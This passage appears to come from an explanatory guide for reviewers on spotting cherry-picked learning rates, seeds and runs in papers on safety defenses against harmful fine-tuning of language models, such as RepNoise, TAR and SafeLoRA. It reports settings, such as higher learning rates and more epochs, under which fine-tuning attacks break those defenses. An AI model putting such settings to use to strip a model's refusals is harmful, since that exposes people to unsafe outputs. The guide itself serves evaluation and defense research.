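Settings may also change between tables, models or methods. This can be a sign of care, because the best learning rate often differs between methods. Google's tuning guide *A scientific approach to improving model performance* recommends assuming that each method in a comparison needs its own learning rate. The changes are harder to explain if no single rule would produce all of them, or if the learning rate changes in each table for the new method but stays the same for the baseline.

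The headline setting may be at the edge of the range the authors tried. Google calls a search space suspicious when its best result is close to the boundary, since a better one may lie beyond it. In ordinary tuning, this means the method may work better than the authors reported. In a safety paper, what it means depends on the claim. If a defense does best at the lowest learning rate tried, the model may have learned very little. If an attack does the most damage at the highest rate tried, the worst case may be outside the range, which is a serious problem for a claim that the safeguard survives. Authors often have a good reason to stop there, such as training that broke down at higher rates, and can explain it in a sentence. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that what counts as a reasonable range depends on what the field accepts, so it asks researchers to state explicitly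 how they chose theirs.

Many papers report only one seed. Fraser and colleagues say that researchers usually run fine-tuning experiments once because of computing costs, and *A Few Steps Further* lists its single seed as a limitation. Even when researchers set several seeds, software can override them. When Tamirisa and colleagues investigated why attacks on TAR varied with the order of the training examples, they found that a widely used data-loading tool was replacing users' seeds with a default one. A team could therefore mistakenly believe that it had shuffled the data differently in each run.

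Relying on a single seed matters most when a method is known to be unstable. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the RepNoise defense, gives results for two other seeds in its appendix. At a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, the defense withstood three epochs of attack with one seed but failed after one epoch with the other. The main paper omits averages over seeds because the method was so sensitive, although that sensitivity is also a strong reason to report them.

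Reviewers should also check whether the ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a method at a time, cover the learning rate and step count. A paper may vary the dataset, the model size and every term of the loss but not these two settings, perhaps because authors see an ablation as a test of their own ideas and the learning rate as routine. *Antibody* (2026), by contrast, compares its defense with Booster over 10 to 100 epochs and at several learning rates. Antibody's harmful score stayed below 10% at every number of epochs tested but began to rise significantly at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, so readers can see roughly where the protection starts to weaken.

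An average can hide a group of prompts or attacks on which the safeguard fails, as the averaged attack scores in TAR's main table did. SORRY-Bench, which Fraser and colleagues used, has 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories. A model that answered every request in one category and refused all the others would have a harmful response rate of only 2.3%. Authors usually report the average because it is the benchmark's standard score. They may also distrust a single category's score, since one answer out of ten changes the rate by ten points.

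### Which signs are stronger together

Signs of cherry-picking are stronger evidence when several concern the same choice. If the authors don't explain the learning rate, change it between models and leave it out of the ablations, they evidently considered more than one value, but readers can't see how other values would have performed. A single seed is more worrying when the lead over the baseline is small and the authors probably tried many settings, because luck could then account for much of the lead. A headline setting at the edge of the range is more serious in a paper that makes a worst-case claim.

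Warning signs that share an innocent explanation add much less evidence of cherry-picking than independent ones. A small computing budget can explain a single seed, a narrow hyperparameter range and a missing ablation, so a reviewer shouldn't count them as three separate pieces of evidence. A small budget is a less convincing explanation if the paper includes forty ablation runs and none of them varies the learning rate.

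### What to ask for

Reviewers can ask for the number of runs and the selection rule. This is the easiest request for authors to answer, since it takes a few sentences and no computing time. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reproduces an older NeurIPS checklist that already covered the selection rule. If the authors tried only one setting, picking the best run can't have inflated the result, though the setting may still be unusual. If they tried twenty, the reviewer can use the best-of-*k* formula to estimate the inflation. If they tuned by hand and don't remember how many settings they tried, nobody can estimate the inflation from the paper.

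The rule for choosing which setting to report can decide which method looks safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions. The most accurate ordinary LoRA version gave harmful responses to 3.62% of the test prompts. The safest SafeLoRA version did so for 3.29%, which makes SafeLoRA look slightly safer, but the most accurate SafeLoRA version did so for 6.72%, which makes it look almost twice as harmful. The researchers reported results under both rules. If a paper reports only one of the SafeLoRA figures, readers need to know the rule to interpret it.

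Next, the reviewer can ask for results at half and double the learning rate, and at half and double the step count. Authors who ran a sweep may already have them. Otherwise, they need four short runs for each method. Either way, they should report task performance as well as safety.

This request has a precedent in research on inputs designed to fool a model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. If it does, the original attack was too short to test the defense properly. The guide also notes that smaller steps generally require proportionally more of them, so an attack at half the learning rate shouldn't reassure a reviewer unless it also ran for longer.

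The main tests of the RepNoise defense used learning rates up to 8 × 10⁻⁵. In its appendix, *Representation Noising* reports that attacks with 10,000 examples succeeded at that rate when they lasted two epochs instead of one. The developers also broke the defense in one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁴. They explain that they left this stronger attack out of the main paper because they wanted to show settings at which other methods had succeeded. A reviewer could discuss this reason with them.

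Third, the reviewer can ask for a new run at the headline setting, with a new seed and new test prompts. One run is a noisy check, because even without selective reporting the new score will be worse than the old one about half the time. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 3 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. A 4-point rise in the harmful response rate is therefore unremarkable, while a rise of more than 7 points would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. With three to five new seeds, the reviewer can be more confident.

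The fresh runs and the neighboring settings answer different questions, so the reviewer needs both.

| Fresh runs at the headline setting | Neighboring settings | Most likely explanation | What the authors can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse than the published result | Also worse | The published run was lucky | The average of the fresh runs, not the original score |
| About the same | About the same | The result holds in this part of the range | The result within the range tested |
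| About the same | Much worse | The effect is real but narrow | The result at that setting only |

Other people have no reason to use a setting whose good result disappears on a rerun. If the result replicates but nearby settings don't produce it, the setting may still be useful to a developer who can copy it exactly.

Requesting the full log takes the most work, because the authors have to prepare it and the reviewer has to read it. Luo and colleagues wrote instructions for auditing automated research systems from the paper, code and execution logs together. The auditor checks whether the system tuned hyperparameters on test results, and whether it used the test data only once, after training was final. A human reviewer can make the same checks. A sweep log can also show the order of the runs, and so whether the authors widened or narrowed the search after seeing a safety score.

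### How many hidden runs a result can bear

Sometimes the authors can't say how many runs they made, or the reviewer has no way to ask. The best-known example of hidden runs comes from a public leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants there in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. The site let some companies test several variants and publish only the score they preferred. (Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models also compete on the site.)

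Singh and colleagues then submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the error bars of about 20 points either way, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

Correcting a score for hidden runs normally requires knowing how many there were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden variants there could have been before a published lead stopped being good evidence. The number depends on how similar the variants were, since the scores of nearly identical variants have nearly the same random error and give a company few extra chances at a high score.

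In their model, a company tests *k* variants and publishes the best, which then leads a fixed competitor by some margin. With scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, they are

variant *i* = *a*ᵢ + √ρ_b × *Z* + √(ρ_w − ρ_b) × *F* + √(1 − ρ_w) × εᵢ

competitor = *c* + √ρ_b × *Z* + √(1 − ρ_b) × ε₀

Here *a*ᵢ and *c* are the models' true abilities. *Z* is luck that every model shares, such as an easy set of questions, *F* is luck that only the company's variants share, and each ε is one model's own luck. All the luck terms are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The correlation is ρ_w between any two variants and ρ_b between a variant and the competitor. The calculation has five steps.

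1. Subtract the competitor's score from the best variant's score. *Z* cancels out.
2. Divide this margin by its standard deviation, √(2(1 − ρ_b)), to get *z*.
3. Suppose that every variant is exactly as good as the competitor. Yang and Chen prove that, if no variant is truly better, this is the case in which luck is most likely to produce a large lead.
4. Work out how strongly the variants' margins are correlated: *r* = 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / (2(1 − ρ_b)).
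5. Calculate the chance that the best of *k* variants leads by at least *z*, and find the largest *k* for which that chance is no more than 5%.

The chance in the last step is

*p* = average over *H* of { 1 − [Φ((*z* − √*r* × *H*) / √(1 − *r*))]ᵏ }

*H* is the luck that all the margins share, and Φ(*x*) is again the chance that a standard normal draw falls below *x*. For a given *H*, the part in square brackets is the chance that one variant's margin stays below *z*. Raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* margins stay below *z*, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one reaches *z*.

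Nobody outside the company knows ρ_w, so the user assumes a lower bound. The bound must hold for every pair of variants, because one unusual variant among near copies still gives the company another chance at a lucky result. The table shows the lead needed with 27 variants when ρ_b is 0.5.

| Lowest correlation between variants | Lead needed (*z*) | Number of independent tries needing the same lead |
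|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

A company that tested only one variant would need a lead of 1.645. The threshold for 27 correlated variants is the same as for roughly 5 to 19 independent ones, so treating them as 27 independent tries would be too strict.

Yang and Chen applied the method to an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. They examined 394 cases in which a model ranked just above one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence even before correcting for hidden variants. The typical lead was 0.17 standard deviations. Ordinary noise was therefore a much more common problem on this leaderboard than hidden selection could have been.

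The top model's lead was larger, at 2.61. If every pair of hidden variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, that lead could hold up even if the provider had picked the best of 17 variants, or of 8 after the researchers also allowed for selection in the quantities they estimated. This doesn't mean the provider tested 17 variants, or any hidden variants at all.

### Applying the method to harmful response rates

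A reviewer could adapt Yang and Chen's method to safety scores, which they didn't study, by measuring how far the new method's harmful response rate falls below the baseline's. The reviewer would also need the standard deviation of that difference, and calculating it requires each model's result on every prompt, not just the two percentages.

The standard deviation and correlations would also have to include random variation between training runs. Yang and Chen calculated theirs by resampling test questions while keeping the trained models fixed. That would miss most of the variation in a defense like RepNoise, whose harmful score in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* nearly tripled when only the seed changed. A safety team would have to repeat at least a few settings with new seeds.

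The correlation also has to be calculated for the same score that the paper reports. In one family of five fine-tuned models, Yang and Chen found a typical correlation of about 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two tests, but 0.46 when they averaged the two test scores. The average gave both tests equal weight, and the smaller test, with 9% of the questions, contributed about 91% of the variance. When they resampled whole subjects in the larger test instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. Safety papers that average over several prompt collections have the same problem. With equal weights and similar prompts, a collection of 200 prompts contributes 3.5 times as much sampling variance as a collection of 700.

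If every run has its own seed but all runs share the same prompts, the hidden runs may be about as correlated with the baseline as with one another. Then ρ_w equals ρ_b, and *r* is one half whatever their value. The lead needed is 2.45 for 10 hidden runs, 2.73 for 27 and 3.05 for 100. Like the best-of-*k* formula, these thresholds aren't suitable for harmful response rates close to zero.

The guarantee also requires a fixed list of candidates. The team may pick from that list however it likes, but may not use the test results to decide what to add. Suppose a team makes five runs, using the test score after each one to choose between two possible next settings. It has trained five models but could have reached 31 settings (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), and the ones it reached depended on which scored well by chance. If it had listed all 31 in advance, a reviewer could use *k* = 31. A researcher adjusting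 the learning rate by hand usually has no such list, so no value of *k* is clearly right.

Even when the method applies, it accounts only for luck. If one hidden setting really does beat the baseline, a large enough lead will pass the test even if every other setting is worse, so reviewers still need to see results for the neighboring settings.

### A worked review

Suppose a paper introduces a way to fine-tune a chat model on legal questions without weakening its refusals. The abstract claims the method is "safer than ordinary fine-tuning". After 700 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the model answers 18% of harmful requests, compared with 31% after ordinary fine-tuning at the same setting. Each figure comes from one run.

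The reviewer first notices that the paper doesn't explain its learning rate or step count. The dataset has 11,200 examples and the batch size is 16, so 700 steps is one epoch, which explains the step count. But on a second model the paper uses a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1,100 steps, again without giving a reason. The 20 ablation runs vary the loss, the LoRA rank and the number of safety examples, but never the learning rate or step count, and a lack of computing time doesn't seem to explain the omission.

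The reviewer then calculates how many hidden runs there could be before the chance of getting a 13-point lead by luck exceeds 5%. From similar work, the reviewer assumes that the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 5 points, so *z* is 2.6 and the probability for a single run is 0.47%. If *r* is one half, the limit is about 17 hidden runs. With no assumption about correlation, it is 10, since ten times 0.47% is just under 5%. These limits aren't enough to dismiss the result or to accept it, so the reviewer asks for the number of runs and the selection rule.

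The authors reply that they ran the new method 24 times. They had fixed the first 16 runs in advance, then added eight near the most promising setting after looking at the test results. They chose the setting with the lowest harmful response rate and ran the baseline once at the same setting. The total is more than 17, and the last eight runs put the sweep outside Yang and Chen's guarantee anyway. They also did not tune the baseline separately. The reviewer therefore asks for three fresh seeds at the headline setting and one run at each neighboring setting, for both methods, all on new prompts.

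| Setting | New method | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline setting (average of three seeds) | 21% | 30% | 9 points |
| Half the learning rate | 27% | 26% | −1 point |
| Double the learning rate | 38% | 41% | 3 points |
| Half the steps | 25% | 27% | 2 points |
| Double the steps | 33% | 34% | 1 point |

Accuracy on legal questions is similar in every row. At the headline setting, the new method's three scores are 17%, 21% and 25%, and the baseline's are 27%, 30% and 33%. The lead has shrunk from 13 points to 9, probably because the original run was somewhat lucky. At the four neighboring settings, the average lead is only about one point, with a standard error of 2.5. The advantage therefore looks real but mostly confined to the headline setting. The evidence that it is confined is weaker than the evidence that it is real, since each neighboring figure comes from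 a single run.

The reviewer recommends publication after revision. The abstract should limit the claim to the headline setting and give the fresh average of 21%, and the table should go in the main text. The paper should also mention that ordinary fine-tuning did better at half the learning rate (26%), which cuts the new method's lead to five points if each method uses its best setting. To keep the general claim, the paper would need more seeds at the neighboring settings and a clear lead there. If the fresh runs at the headline setting had averaged 30%, the reviewer would have recommended rejection, because the paper's main result would have disappeared.

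### Fragility, missing information and intent

A reviewer can't tell from these answers why the hypothetical paper's researchers made their choices. They may have added eight runs out of curiosity and considered the learning rate a detail. An honest team can fail every check because its method is unstable or it had money for only one run. Reviewers can also miss dishonesty if a team chooses a result that happens to replicate or omits runs from the log it hands over.

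An apparent admission of cherry-picking can be misleading. The appendix of *Representation Noising* says the random seeds are "cherry-picked" because every reported result came from the standard seed, 42. Using one standard seed throughout is a reason to think that the developers did not cherry-pick, so the sentence is almost certainly missing a "not". Yang and Chen are also careful to describe their leaderboard results as verdicts on published claims, not on any provider's conduct.

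A reviewer can word the report with the same care. Since the reviewer has no evidence that the authors cherry-picked the learning rate, they can write, "The paper doesn't explain how the authors chose the learning rate, and the advantage nearly disappears when it doubles," which the authors can check and answer.
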